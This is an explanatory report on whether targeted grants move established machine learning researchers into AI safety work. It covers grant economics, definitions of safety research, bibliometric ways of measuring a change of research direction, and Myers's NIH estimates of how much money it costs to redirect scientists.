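# Can targeted grants move mainstream machine learning researchers into AI safety work?

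## What the question means

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend and to keep them from causing serious harm. Governments and foundations that want more of it often reserve money for it, and many hope to draw in established machine learning researchers who made their names on other problems, such as recognising images or translating text. *A Call for AI Safety Research*, published in 2025 by the large philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, invited applications even from people who had "barely thought about" the subjects on offer. It said the funder's staff had seen many researchers switch into safety work over the previous few years. It is harder to establish whether grants make researchers switch. A professor who wins a safety grant may have changed course because of it, may have been heading that way already, or may have relabelled existing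 work as safety research.

### How a research group pays its way

A university machine learning group is typically one professor, a handful of doctoral students and perhaps a postdoctoral researcher or an engineer. In the United States, the university pays the professor for the teaching year, and the professor has to raise most of the group's other funding. Students are paid as teaching assistants to the department or as research assistants to a professor, and NC State's *Financial Aid and Cost* describes both as twenty-hour-a-week jobs in its computer science department. Research assistants are paid from grants and contracts. The professor writes a proposal to a government agency or a company, and most of the money awarded goes to students, according to the guide *How do I pay for my Ph.D.?* (2021).

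Supporting a student costs a grant more than the student's pay. At the University of North Carolina (UNC), a research assistant in computer science cost a grant $65,879 for the year 2023–24. UNC's *Student Compensation* (2023) breaks this down into stipend, summer pay, insurance, tuition and fees, including about $4,700 for computing services. Universities add overhead for buildings and administration, commonly more than half of most of those costs. At a rate of 55 per cent, the total is a little over $90,000 a year for one student, or roughly $560,000 for two students over three years.

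Computing is the other large expense in machine learning. A departmental fee covers ordinary use, but big experiments need rented machines or paid access to a company's models, which professors pay for with grants, gifts or donated credits. Open Philanthropy offered to pay these costs directly.

Most professors therefore manage several funds at once, with different rules. A government grant on one subject may not support a student who works on an unrelated one, whereas a company's unrestricted gift can pay for almost any research. Even a single student may need support from two funds. Under Laney Graduate School's *2026–2027 PhD Funding Rates for Faculty Planning*, a professor at Emory University whose grant does not allow tuition charges must pay tuition from another account. These rules matter later in this report because money given for one purpose can free up money for another.

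### Open and targeted grants

With an open grant, the researcher proposes the subject. This is normal at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of American computer science, where researchers "usually initiate proposals", according to *Chapter I* of its proposal guide. With a targeted grant, the funder chooses the subject first and publishes a call, which describes the research it wants and the terms of the grant.

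Two NSF programmes show the difference. Under NSF's *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025), researchers may propose work in "all aspects of computing". The agency expected to spend about $280 million a year on 400 to 600 awards, typically worth $150,000 to $250,000 a year for three or four years. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) was a targeted call, with part of the money from Open Philanthropy. It offered $10 million in each of two years for about nine awards a year, the smaller kind worth up to $800,000 over three years. (NSF files both documents under "program solicitations", so the official category is no guide to which is which.)

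An award of $800,000 is generous by general academic standards. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, put the median grant at large American research universities, across all fields, at $300,000 over three years. But $800,000 over three years is about $267,000 a year, only a little more than a computer scientist could typically get from NSF for a subject she chose herself, so a professor with a good record in image recognition did not need to take up safety to keep her students paid.

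### Where safety work begins and ends

Whether a grant moved someone into safety work depends on what counts as safety work, and the field has not agreed on a definition. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a broad one that covers any project aiming to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, which would include work on bias and privacy. They also show that many people in the field speak as if only catastrophes from future systems counted, although *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, found research on a much wider range of risks.

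Funders define AI safety work differently. NSF excluded research on defending systems against adversaries from a programme that Open Philanthropy helped fund. This exclusion fits the definition in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), in which safety concerns unintended harm. Two years later, Open Philanthropy put adversarial machine learning first on its own list of 21 research areas. A project on attacks against language models could therefore be ineligible under NSF's call but a priority under Open Philanthropy's.

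Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a good test of these boundaries because it is so close to ordinary image recognition. A classifier trained on a thousand kinds of object will give one of those thousand names to any image, even one unlike anything in its training data. A detector computes a score from the model's outputs or internal activity and flags the image if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. This matters for safety when, for example, a self-driving car meets a strange emergency scene. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list this kind of detection among the field's technical topics, and NSF named unjustified confidence on unfamiliar data as a failure it wanted researchers to address, but none of Open Philanthropy's 21 areas is devoted to it.

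Spotting unfamiliar kinds of images may just be a matter of good recognition, rather than a separate subject. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained classifiers on some classes of image and tested whether they could spot images from classes left out. On the standard small benchmarks, this ability correlated with ordinary accuracy at 0.95. The team then took the simplest detection method, raised the classifier's accuracy with longer training and more varied training images, adjusted the detection score, and beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. This suggests that image recognition specialists could advance safety by continuing their existing work.

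The link between accuracy and detection is weaker in newer work. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 models that shared a network design and training data and differed only in how they were trained, using 21 detectors on eight test sets. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard model, about 76 per cent, and then slipped slightly. The decline is so small (a rank correlation of −0.08) that it hardly amounts to a trade-off, but above that level a gain in accuracy is no longer evidence of a gain in detection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that popular detectors, despite their safety aim, measure the wrong thing. These detectors treat a model's uncertainty as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, but a model can also be uncertain about a blurred picture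 of a familiar object.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human preferences, raises the same difficulty at a larger scale. People pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. This makes the model more likely to do what its users want, which is close to the definition of safety work, but it also makes the model a better product. A commenter on the post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. The post itself argued that RLHF mattered little commercially, because training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well.

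Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to replace this sort of argument with a measurement. They computed a general capability score for a set of chat models from a dozen standard tests, then checked how closely various safety benchmarks followed it. Two benchmarks of human preference had correlations of 79 and 62 per cent with general capability; ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at about 68 per cent. More capable models did worse on a benchmark of sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's opinion back. Ren and colleagues would count work as safety research only if its goal can be separated from general capability in this way. By their test, a researcher who reduces sycophancy is doing safety work and one who raises a model's preference ranking probably is not, though both train models on human judgements. However, a correlation across finished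 models cannot show whether the training made any one of them less harmful.

NSF applied a version of the same idea in its call for proposals, excluding those that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better accuracy on standard tasks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's test depends on the purpose of the research, which applicants can rewrite more easily than any other part of a proposal.

### One grant, four histories

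Petra Nowak, a hypothetical professor, has spent twelve years making image classifiers more accurate. She has four doctoral students. An open grant pays two of them, an unrestricted gift from a company pays another, and the department pays the last for teaching. Under a call for safety proposals much like NSF's, Nowak wins $800,000 over three years to study how to detect unfamiliar images in hospital scanning. When the grant ends, she has five papers on the subject, a public test set, and two students close to finishing their doctorates on it. What did the funder's money do?

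The grant may have caused redirection, a change in what a researcher studies that would not have happened without the programme. In this scenario, Nowak had never worked on unfamiliar inputs and had no plans to. Without the call for proposals, she would have had both students work on accuracy. Instead, they learned a different literature, and she dropped two projects she had been looking forward to.

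The grant may instead have paid for relabelling, meaning that Nowak used the funder's words to describe research she would have done anyway. In that case, she had already planned five papers on better training methods. More accurate classifiers also tend to be better at spotting unfamiliar images, at least over part of the accuracy range, so she could add a test on unfamiliar scans to each paper and open it with a paragraph about patients without writing anything false. NSF's exclusion is meant to rule out exactly this case, but a reviewer applying it must decide from the proposal alone whether safety is the main result or a by-product.

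Selection is the tendency of a call to attract and fund people already close to its subject or moving toward it. Suppose a hospital collaborator had shown Nowak some alarming errors a year earlier, and when the call appeared she already had a student on the problem and was drafting an application for an open grant. Her turn to safety is then real, and the five papers are as useful as they would be if the grant had changed her mind, but she would have written them with other funding. The grant did not recruit her, though the funder may still have gained something if it let her work faster or on a larger scale.

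In the last history, the grant causes displacement, meaning it frees other money for the researcher's old work. Nowak was already using the company's gift to support a student working on unfamiliar inputs, and planned to take on another. The safety grant covers both students' costs instead, so she spends the gift on two new students in image recognition. Every dollar of the grant goes to safety work, as the terms require, but its effect is to increase the group's work on image recognition.

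Displacement overlaps with selection, since in both histories Nowak would have done the safety work anyway, but in displacement the freed money stays in her group and pays for her old subject. There is some evidence on how professors would use such money. Myers and Tham asked 4,175 American professors to imagine a grant they could spend on any research, and to pick from five options the two most important changes it would let them make. The most common choice, at 61 per cent, was enlarging ongoing projects, while 33 per cent chose projects less related to their current work. The grant was imaginary, only about 3 per cent of the people approached completed the survey, and the sample runs from medicine to history, so the exact figures deserve little weight. They do suggest that professors tend to spend money that isn't tied to a subject on more of the work they already do.

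Real cases will often be mixed. One of Nowak's students might move to a new problem while the other keeps working on accuracy under a new title.

### What the funder sees

NSF required each grantee to submit annual reports and a final report within 120 days of the grant's end, covering accomplishments, participants, publications and other products, and impacts, along with a summary for the public. Nowak could submit the same final report in all four histories and certify it as accurate. It would list five papers, one test set, two students and $800,000 spent on the approved project. The histories differ in what she would have done without the grant and what the rest of her group was doing meanwhile, and a list of the project's results includes neither.

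To tell the histories apart, an evaluator has to compare the substance of the research done by Nowak's whole group before and after the award. Looking only at papers from the funded project would miss displacement, and counting safety words would miss relabelling.

If Nowak's work did change, an evaluator still has to determine whether the grant caused it. Comparing her publications before and after the grant is not enough, because they would shift in the same way if the hospital's errors had already changed her mind. The evaluator needs some evidence of what she would have done without the grant, and the most obvious source is similar researchers who did not get the money.

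The question also covers whether the change lasts. Suppose the grant did redirect Nowak. Four months after it ends, when the final report is due, her two students are still writing up their research and publishing papers. A year later they have left, she needs money to pay new ones, and her best chance of a new grant may be in image recognition, where reviewers know her name.

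## How a change of direction is measured

People who study science funding measure a change of direction by turning a researcher's publications into numbers and comparing those from before a grant with those from after it. An evaluator could read Petra Nowak's papers to judge whether she had changed direction, but nobody can do that for the thousands of researchers in a large funding study. Two readers might also disagree about where image recognition ends and safety work begins.

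### From papers to topics

The easiest starting point is the subject codes that papers already carry. Physicists long labelled their papers with a standard scheme of 67 main topics, and *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution* (Jia, Wang and Szymanski, 2017) used these codes to follow 14,715 physicists. A related study, *Become a better you* (2021), shows how to calculate a researcher's topic distribution from such codes. In its example, a researcher has one paper with codes 66 and 68 and another with codes 05, 61 and 68. Each paper is divided equally among its codes, and the shares are then averaged across the two papers. Code 68 gets half of one paper and a third of the other, an average of 5/12. Code 66 gets 1/4, and codes 05 and 61 get 1/6 each.

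If a field has no good codes for classifying papers by topic, papers can be sorted by their citations instead. A program groups papers that cite one another or cite the same earlier work, and each group counts as a topic. Madsen (2021), in *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?*, used a map that Leiden University had built from 20 million papers, and recorded the share of each British grantee's papers in each of 868 clusters. Rewording an abstract does not move a paper to another cluster, though citing different people might.

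Another method uses a text model to compare the words in papers. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, studied 21 calls from a Swedish foundation. They took the title and abstract of every paper, removed common words, gave rare words extra weight, and used a program to condense the vocabulary into 200 topics, each a weighted mixture of words that tend to occur together. They then ran the text of each call through the same model, scored every paper by how close it was to the call, and averaged each researcher's scores by year.

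Evaluators can now also use a language model to sort the papers. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, used one to identify which of about 142,000 papers dealt with natural language processing (NLP), based on their titles and abstracts, and checked 402 of the labels by hand. The NLP label was correct for 94 per cent of the papers given it at NLP conferences and 79 per cent at general machine learning conferences. Most of the mistakes at the general conferences were papers on some general technique that happened to use a language model. Identifying safety papers this way would probably be similarly difficult for work like Nowak's, which is close to ordinary image recognition.

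### Comparing two distributions

The usual way to compare two topic distributions is cosine similarity. With three topics, and shares a₁, a₂, a₃ in one period and b₁, b₂, b₃ in another, the formula is:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) ÷ [√(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²)]

The result is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the two periods have no topic in common.

Suppose Nowak's group published ten papers in the three years before her grant, with eight on recognition accuracy, two on faster training and none on unfamiliar images. The group's distribution is (0.8, 0.2, 0). During the grant it publishes ten more, with four on accuracy, one on training and five on unfamiliar images, so its new distribution is (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). The top line of the formula is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.34. The two square roots are about 0.825 and 0.648, and their product is about 0.534. Dividing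 0.34 by 0.534 gives a similarity of about 0.64.

The similarity score depends heavily on how finely the map divides research. If all three of Nowak's subjects fell into a single cluster called "computer vision", her similarity would be 1. When Madsen replaced the 868 clusters with 3,972 smaller ones, the average similarity between open-grant holders' earlier papers and the papers from their grants fell from 0.66 to 0.58, although the papers were the same kind of work as before. A score of 0.64 therefore means little unless it is compared with another score from the same map.

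### How much researchers move anyway

Researchers change subjects without help from funders, and they seem to do it more than they used to. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, studied 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers each. They linked any two of a physicist's papers that shared a reference and treated the resulting clusters as topics. Physicists who started in the 1970s switched topic between one paper and the next more often than those who started two or three decades earlier, but the number of topics in a career hardly changed. A check on computer scientists led to similar conclusions.

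Switching also became more common as careers went on, peaking around the twentieth year. Nowak is twelve years into her career, so she would probably switch more often over the next few years with or without a grant. An evaluator who compared her only with her own earlier record would credit the grant with switching that would probably have happened anyway.

Published estimates of how much researchers ordinarily change direction conflict. Jia and colleagues found that most physicists changed little between their first eight papers and their last eight. *Explore with caution* (2019) also applied cosine similarity to physics codes, but compared the first and last years of careers that began in 1980, and the most common result was an almost complete change. The likely reason is that a single year may contain only a paper or two, so overlap is partly luck. Zeng and colleagues used another measure,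 which would count a physicist who rotates among the same three topics for thirty years as switching constantly, while Jia and colleagues' measure might show no change at all. A funding study therefore has to calculate its own baseline by applying its measure to similar researchers over the same years.

Research topics in artificial intelligence have also been changing quickly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that large language models had become the dominant topic across publication venues by 2025 and that their methods had spread into computer vision. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found a similar earlier shift, in which two long-established machine learning conferences grew steadily closer in subject to a newer one founded by pioneers of deep learning. If a call for safety proposals mentions language models, the work of a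 vision researcher who follows these trends will move closer to the call's subject even if the researcher never reads it.

Individual authors in the field look steadier. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) measured how far authors in five subfields moved between adjacent periods, on a scale where zero means no change, and found medians of 0.25 to 0.30. The study describes this as stability, but an evaluator using a simple before-and-after comparison could still mistake this much movement for the effect of a grant.

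Where researchers publish is a poor guide to what they study. Jurgens followed 4,181 established NLP researchers and found that the share of their papers at general machine learning conferences rose from about 4 per cent in 2015 to 31 per cent in 2025. Jurgens attributes the rise more to new habits about where to publish than to new topics.

### Finding someone to compare with

To separate the grant's effect from all this movement, evaluators look for matched controls, meaning researchers who resembled the grantees beforehand but did not get the grant. For each Swedish call, Mancuso and Broström listed everyone in the country who was publishing in the relevant fields, typically about 6,000 people. They then matched applicants with non-applicants who had similar seniority, publication records and other traits, and whose work had been about as close to the call in each of the previous five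 years.

The next step is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the controls' change from the grantees' change:

effect = (grantees after − grantees before) − (controls after − controls before)

Here is an invented example, using average similarity to a call:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantees | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Matched controls | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

The grantees moved 0.15 toward the call, and the controls moved 0.10 without a grant. The estimated effect of the grant is the difference, 0.05, which is a third of what the funder would estimate from its grantees alone. The two groups can start from different scores because the calculation uses only changes.

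The comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the grant, which nobody can observe directly. Mancuso and Broström tested whether the groups had changed in parallel before each call and found no significant divergence. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because they had chosen the controls partly for having similar scores in those same years.

The bigger problem is influences the evaluator has no record of. In the history where a hospital's alarming errors changed Nowak's mind, all her published papers up to the award are still about accuracy. Her matched control has the same publication record but had no such experience. Their research diverges just as the grant begins, and difference-in-differences attributes the whole gap to the grant. In the published version of *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso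 and Broström (2026) say they do not claim to have definitively separated the effect of treatment from that of selection.

The choice of control group also affects which effect is measured. Rejected applicants are a closer match to grant winners than people who never applied, because they too wanted to work on the subject. But if writing a proposal changes what people study, rejected applicants will have changed as well, and comparing winners with them will miss that part of the call's effect.

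Madsen compared holders of targeted grants with holders of open ones, matching them on seven attributes, including citations, career length, discipline and grant size. Brady, Traag and colleagues also used open grants as their baseline in *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, reasoning that research topics shift even without a funder steering them. This comparison separates the effect of targeting from the effect of funding itself, but it can't show how either group differs from researchers with no grant, a limitation Madsen acknowledges.

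### Choices that change the answer

Nowak's similarity of 0.64 came from all ten papers her group published during the grant. Five of them acknowledge the grant, and all five are on unfamiliar images. Counting only those five gives a distribution of (0, 0, 1) and a similarity of zero to her earlier work, which would suggest she had changed direction completely. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, by RoRI, an institute that studies research funding, found the same gap among real researchers in Norway and Switzerland. Papers acknowledging targeted grants had a distinctive focus, but the researchers' output as a whole shifted much less.

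All of a researcher's papers together are better evidence of redirection than only those that acknowledge the grant. Papers that acknowledge a grant are supposed to be on its subject, so they mostly confirm that the researcher kept to the terms. They also don't show whether the funded work displaced other work. But when all papers are averaged, a big group's routine output can hide a real change in one part of its work. Mancuso and Broström worried that winners might have used the money to publish more on every subject, which would dilute their average, but they found no significant difference in output between winners and rejected applicants.

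An evaluator must also decide what to compare the later papers with. Comparing them with a researcher's own past papers measures how much her work changed, but not which topic she moved to. If Nowak's five new papers had been about generating images, her similarity to her past would still be 0.64. Comparing them with the call shows whether she moved toward its topic. If the call were entirely about unfamiliar images, her similarity to it would rise from 0 to 0.77 in the original example, but would stay at 0 if she had taken up image generation.

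However, a score against the call is less informative when the call is broad, because researchers can fit it without changing direction much. A text model applied to titles and abstracts will also give a higher score to a professor who has only adopted the funder's vocabulary. Using both comparisons helps detect this, since a researcher whose papers move closer to the call's wording but stay in the same citation clusters may well have only relabelled their work.

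The length of follow-up also matters. A short study may miss most of a real change, because papers that appear in a grant's first year often report work that began before it, and *Become a better you* suggests that large changes of direction build up gradually. A long study picks up more of the ordinary drift in what researchers work on. In *Explore with caution*, for example, physicists with short careers had the most similar first and last years. Mancuso and Broström followed people for five years on either side of a call and averaged scores over three-year windows, which makes the scores less erratic for people who publish little but makes it harder to tell when a change began.

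Any study that compares researchers' papers across several periods also leaves out people who stop publishing. Madsen required at least two papers from before the grant, two from the grant itself and two from afterwards, and only 10,475 of 31,839 grants qualified. A professor who left her university to do unpublished safety work at a company would be missing from such a sample, even though a safety funder might consider her a great success.

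### What publications leave out

Topic distributions describe what papers are about, so they can miss a change in a researcher's purpose. Someone who has spent years training language models on human preferences to improve the models' ratings might start using the same training to reduce sycophancy. Her new papers would share much of their vocabulary and citations with her earlier ones, so the measured similarity could stay close to 1 even if the grant had changed her goals entirely. This is a particular weakness when measuring moves into safety work, because many people define safety work by its purpose.

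Some results of a grant never become papers. Nowak's public test set might be more useful to other researchers than anything she wrote about it, and the two projects she dropped to make time for it don't appear in the publication record. RoRI notes that its analysis covered only publications, so it missed exchanges with people outside academia, such as patents and contracts.

Students are probably the most serious omission. Mancuso and Broström tracked only the lead applicants, and suggest that later work look at the more junior people on the same proposals. Suppose Nowak goes back to image recognition when her grant ends, while the two students who wrote their doctorates on unfamiliar images spend their careers on safety at other institutions. Their later papers won't have her name on them, so someone studying only grantees would conclude that the effect had worn off.

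## What it costs to move an established researcher

A professor who takes up a new subject has to learn an unfamiliar literature, and for a year or two she may publish less and win fewer grants than colleagues who stayed in their fields. The time, output and standing she gives up are her switching cost. A funder has to offer enough to make up for it, so its size limits what targeted grants can do. The most detailed estimate comes from biomedicine, where Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used grant applications to work out how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction by a given amount.

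### Calls at the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, awards both open and targeted grants. Each targeted call, known at NIH as a request for applications, has its own budget and review panel. One call was for new technologies to study the human microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body. The applications Myers studied date from 2002 to 2009, according to ACSH, an American group that comments on science and health.

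If NIH had mostly chosen fashionable subjects for its calls, many scientists would have applied anyway, and the estimate would make moving them look cheaper than it is. Myers's online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* describes two influences on the choice, based on conversations with NIH staff. Members of Congress ask for research on particular diseases, though NIH tends to fold these requests into broader calls. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, for example, it asked for a Zika vaccine as part of a call covering many dangerous viruses and bacteria. Staff also use calls to fill gaps where NIH has no active grants. Thomas Insel, as director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said one purpose of calls was to open up neglected fields.

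Scientists may neglect a field because they find it dull or unpromising. If so, part of the price Myers measured would be compensation for unattractive work, and moving to a distant topic would by itself cost less than the estimate. Myers did check whether the calls followed "hot" topics and found no sign that they did.

### The distance between a scientist and a call

Myers measured how far a scientist would have to move by comparing the text of each call with the scientist's earlier papers, using the algorithm that finds related articles in PubMed, the US government's index of medical research. The algorithm resembles the cosine similarity described earlier but gives extra weight to rare topics. A topic's weight in a document grows with the number of times it occurs there and includes the factor √(1/f), where f is the topic's frequency across all documents. The algorithm multiplies each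 topic's weights in the two documents and adds up the products. The factor is 10 for a topic found in one document in 100 and 2 for a topic found in one in four. If two texts mention both topics equally often, the rarer one therefore adds 25 times as much to the score (100 versus 4).

Another problem for Myers was that a scientist's proposal can be closer to her past work, or further from it, than the call's general wording suggests. Myers could measure this distance directly from the proposals of those who applied, and used the pattern among applicants to predict how far everyone else would have had to move.

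The resulting scores are hard to interpret by themselves, so the appendix gives examples based on a scientist whose latest project is a trial of a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. If her next project were as similar to this one as the average NIH application is to its author's past work, it might be a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, also in rhesus monkeys. A project one standard deviation more similar would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, and a project one standard deviation less similar would be a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. An outsider would probably put all four in the same field. The cost Myers reports for moving a scientist by one standard deviation is for a move about as large as the one from dengue to the immunodeficiency virus.

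### Who applies

About 140,000 scientists could have applied to these calls. Myers paired each scientist with each call, which gave 20.2 million pairs, and recorded whether the scientist applied. Scientists applied in only 5.5 of every 10,000 pairs, or fewer than eighty applications per call.

The model treats a call as a market that a scientist may enter if the likely reward exceeds the cost. In simplified form, it is:

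chance of applying = a + σ × similarity + φ × purse + δ × expected rivals + other factors

The purse is the total money set aside for the call. The coefficient σ is the increase in a scientist's chance of applying for each extra unit of similarity, φ is the increase for each extra unit of money, and δ, which is negative, is the change for each extra expected rival. The other factors include the year, the institute offering the money and each scientist's general readiness to apply.

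Rivals need their own term because rich calls attract crowds. A scientist who ignores a rich call may want the money but expect too much competition, and a model without rivals would wrongly conclude that money hardly matters to her. Nobody recorded how many rivals each scientist expected, so Myers estimated the number:

1. Fit the model without rivals and use it to predict every scientist's chance of applying to every call.
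2. For each scientist and call, add up the predicted chances of everyone else. The total stands in for the number of rivals she would expect.
3. Fit the model again with this total included.

In one version, accounting for rivals raised the estimated effect of money by about 70 per cent. The method assumes that the closeness of a scientist's work to a call's subject affects other people only by making her a likelier competitor. This would be false if, say, specialists close to the subject persuaded colleagues to apply, but Myers heard nothing of the kind from past applicants.

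In the same version, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity raised the chance of applying by 17.5 per 10,000, and an increase of one standard deviation in money raised it by 4.1 per 10,000.

### The price of a small move

The trade-off between money and distance follows from these two numbers. If a call lies further from a scientist's past work by an amount d, her chance of applying falls by σ × d. If the purse grows by an amount m, her chance rises by φ × m. The two changes cancel out when:

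m = (σ ÷ φ) × d

A call one standard deviation further away therefore needs a purse about 4.3 standard deviations larger (17.5 ÷ 4.1). This ratio ranges from about 3.2 to 5.6 when Myers scores similarity in other ways, such as using all of a scientist's papers instead of those from the past five years.

Economists prefer to state this kind of trade-off in percentages, as an elasticity. Here it is the percentage change in similarity that scientists will accept for a one per cent change in expected funding:

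elasticity = (φ × P) ÷ (σ × S)

In *The Economics of Science*, lecture slides on the article, Myers (2024) puts the elasticity of research direction with respect to funding at about 0.1, so 10 per cent more money changes direction by about 1 per cent. ACSH describes a project one standard deviation away as about 30 per cent less similar. At an elasticity of 0.1, a move that large would take 300 per cent more money, or four times the original amount.

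The abstract of Myers's 2018 working paper put the cost of a move of one standard deviation at a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That abstract is reproduced in *The elasticity of science*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The abstract of the published 2020 article says only that a small change requires "a substantial amount of funding". The estimate seems not to have changed, since the article's appendix still gives a fourfold increase.

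The fourfold figure refers to expected funding, which is the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder could raise expected funding by accepting more applicants as well as by paying each winner more. The figure is also an extrapolation, because Myers estimated the slope from much smaller differences between calls and extended it in a straight line. If a move of one standard deviation takes 4.3 standard deviations more money, very few calls in the data can have offered enough to show scientists making that choice. The general finding that scientists care far more about similarity than about money is better supported than the million-dollar estimate.

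### The premium that nobody competes away

Myers also estimated the cost by comparing what scientists could expect to receive from targeted and open grants. If changing direction were free, scientists would move to whichever competition paid better, and the extra applicants would lower the chances of winning there until the two were worth the same. Any remaining gap is roughly what scientists require to move.

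Suppose an open grant pays $400,000 and one applicant in five wins, so applying is worth $80,000 on average. A targeted grant pays $440,000 and three applicants in ten win, so applying is worth $132,000, or 65 per cent more. If switching fields had no downside, more researchers would apply for the targeted grant until its success rate fell to about 18 per cent and applying was again worth $80,000. If they don't apply, something other than money is deterring them.

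These numbers are invented, except for the 65 per cent premium, which ACSH reports from Myers's working paper. Most of that premium must have come from better odds of winning, because NIH's targeted awards were only about 8 per cent larger in their first year than open awards in the same research area and year, although the gap was about 22 per cent when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. Applications to targeted calls were also less similar to the applicant's past work than open applications were, so the scientists who received the premium did have to shift their research somewhat.

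As Myers points out, this method attributes the whole premium to distance, but scientists may like or dislike targeted calls for other reasons. For example, a call with an inconvenient deadline would need a premium even if its subject suited everyone.

### What the funder gets for the extra money

The premium paid to persuade researchers to move could have funded more research by people content to stay where they were. In 2018, Myers judged that the costs and benefits of targeted and open grants were about equal. The published article is more favourable to targeted grants, concluding that they draw more productive scientists, whose work may more than make up for the extra cost.

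The applicants' earlier records show little sign of this advantage. In the sample Myers used to study productivity, both groups had published about 17 papers as first or last author, the positions that usually mark the main contributors in biomedicine. Their first major NIH grants dated from the same year on average. Applicants to targeted calls had published in slightly less prominent journals, and fewer of them were new to NIH funding (20 per cent, against 26 per cent). The difference appears after the funding decision, when applicants to targeted calls published an average of 10.3 first- or last-author papers and applicants for open grants published 9.0. These averages include unfunded applicants, so they do not measure the effect of the money. Myers estimated that effect and found that targeted grants led to at least as many publications as open ones. In the estimate with the most controls,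 winning either kind of grant raised the average prominence of the journals a scientist published in by about 7 per cent.

So NIH did not appear to get worse science by choosing the subject, which is a common fear about targeted funding. But papers and journals measure general productivity, and a funder that wants a particular problem solved may value a paper on that problem more than one on another. If a call draws productive people away from other important work, society also loses what they would have done there, and the funder's accounts don't include that loss.

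Myers adds that the results apply at the scale at which NIH used calls in those years. A much larger programme would run out of willing researchers working on nearby subjects and have to pay others to move from more distant ones.

### Knowledge, equipment and company

Myers's estimate puts a price on moving without saying what scientists are being compensated for. The appendix suggests several things, beginning with equipment. A single piece of laboratory equipment in biomedicine often costs more than $100,000, and a scientist who changes subject may have to leave it idle and buy another. (Machine learning groups, which mostly rent general-purpose computers, may have less to lose in this way.)

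Knowledge is harder to replace. A specialist knows which results to trust and which problems others have failed to solve, and this shapes both the ideas she comes up with and her ability to carry them out. Gautheron (2023) studied how the effort of learning new topics affected particle physicists as opportunities in their field changed. The study used optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that grew out of the problem of moving piles of earth into holes with the least work. Here, the piles are the physicists' research effort on each topic in an earlier period, and the holes are their effort on each topic in a later one. One can infer which moves were difficult from the topics people moved between.

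An invented example shows how the effort of learning a new topic affects the way a field shifts. Three topics, A, B and C, lie in a row, with ten physicists on A and ten on B. Opportunities on A disappear, and C now needs ten people. Suppose the effort of a move is the square of its distance, so moving to the next topic takes 1 unit and moving from A to C takes 4. Moving the ten people on A straight to C takes 40 units. If the ten on B move to C and the ten on A replace them, the total is 20, and C gets the people it needs without anyone moving more than one step.

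Gautheron found that the difficulty of learning a new topic affected where physicists moved their effort. Social capital, the advantages a researcher gets from her relationships with other scientists, mattered more for moves between distant topics. This makes sense if colleagues can supply knowledge that a newcomer lacks. Petra Nowak, the hypothetical expert on image recognition, could start work on unfamiliar hospital scans with the skills and software she already has. But she would depend for years on someone who knew formal logic if she wanted to prove mathematically that a medical device never exceeds a safe dose.

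Established researchers in a new field can also make it harder to enter. After leading scientists die unexpectedly, researchers from neighbouring fields move into their subjects, according to work by Pierre Azoulay and co-authors that Myers cites. The leading scientists may have acted as gatekeepers, or they may have been hard to compete with. In either case, part of the difficulty of switching lies in the new field, and newcomers would still face it even if they already knew the subject.

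Finally, scientists may just like what they do. Myers cites work by Scott Stern, who studied how pay varied with the freedom to do science. The best scientists tend to attract both higher salaries and more freedom, so Stern removed the effect of ability by comparing job offers made to the same person. If scientists value the kind of work they do, a grant has to compensate them for giving it up, as well as pay for any new equipment and training.

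Some of this resistance to moving may be useful. In a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, scientists divide their effort between a technology that is profitable now and one that might be profitable later. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that demand will shift to the neglected technology, and a 50 per cent chance that somebody else will have overtaken a scientist's early progress by then. She has only a 10 per cent chance of being rewarded, while society has a 20 per cent chance of benefiting, because whoever overtakes her builds on her work. Scientists therefore put too little effort into neglected subjects. This is a reason to pay people to enter them, but it also means that switching costs do some good by keeping specialists in unfashionable fields that may turn out to matter.

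### The pivot penalty

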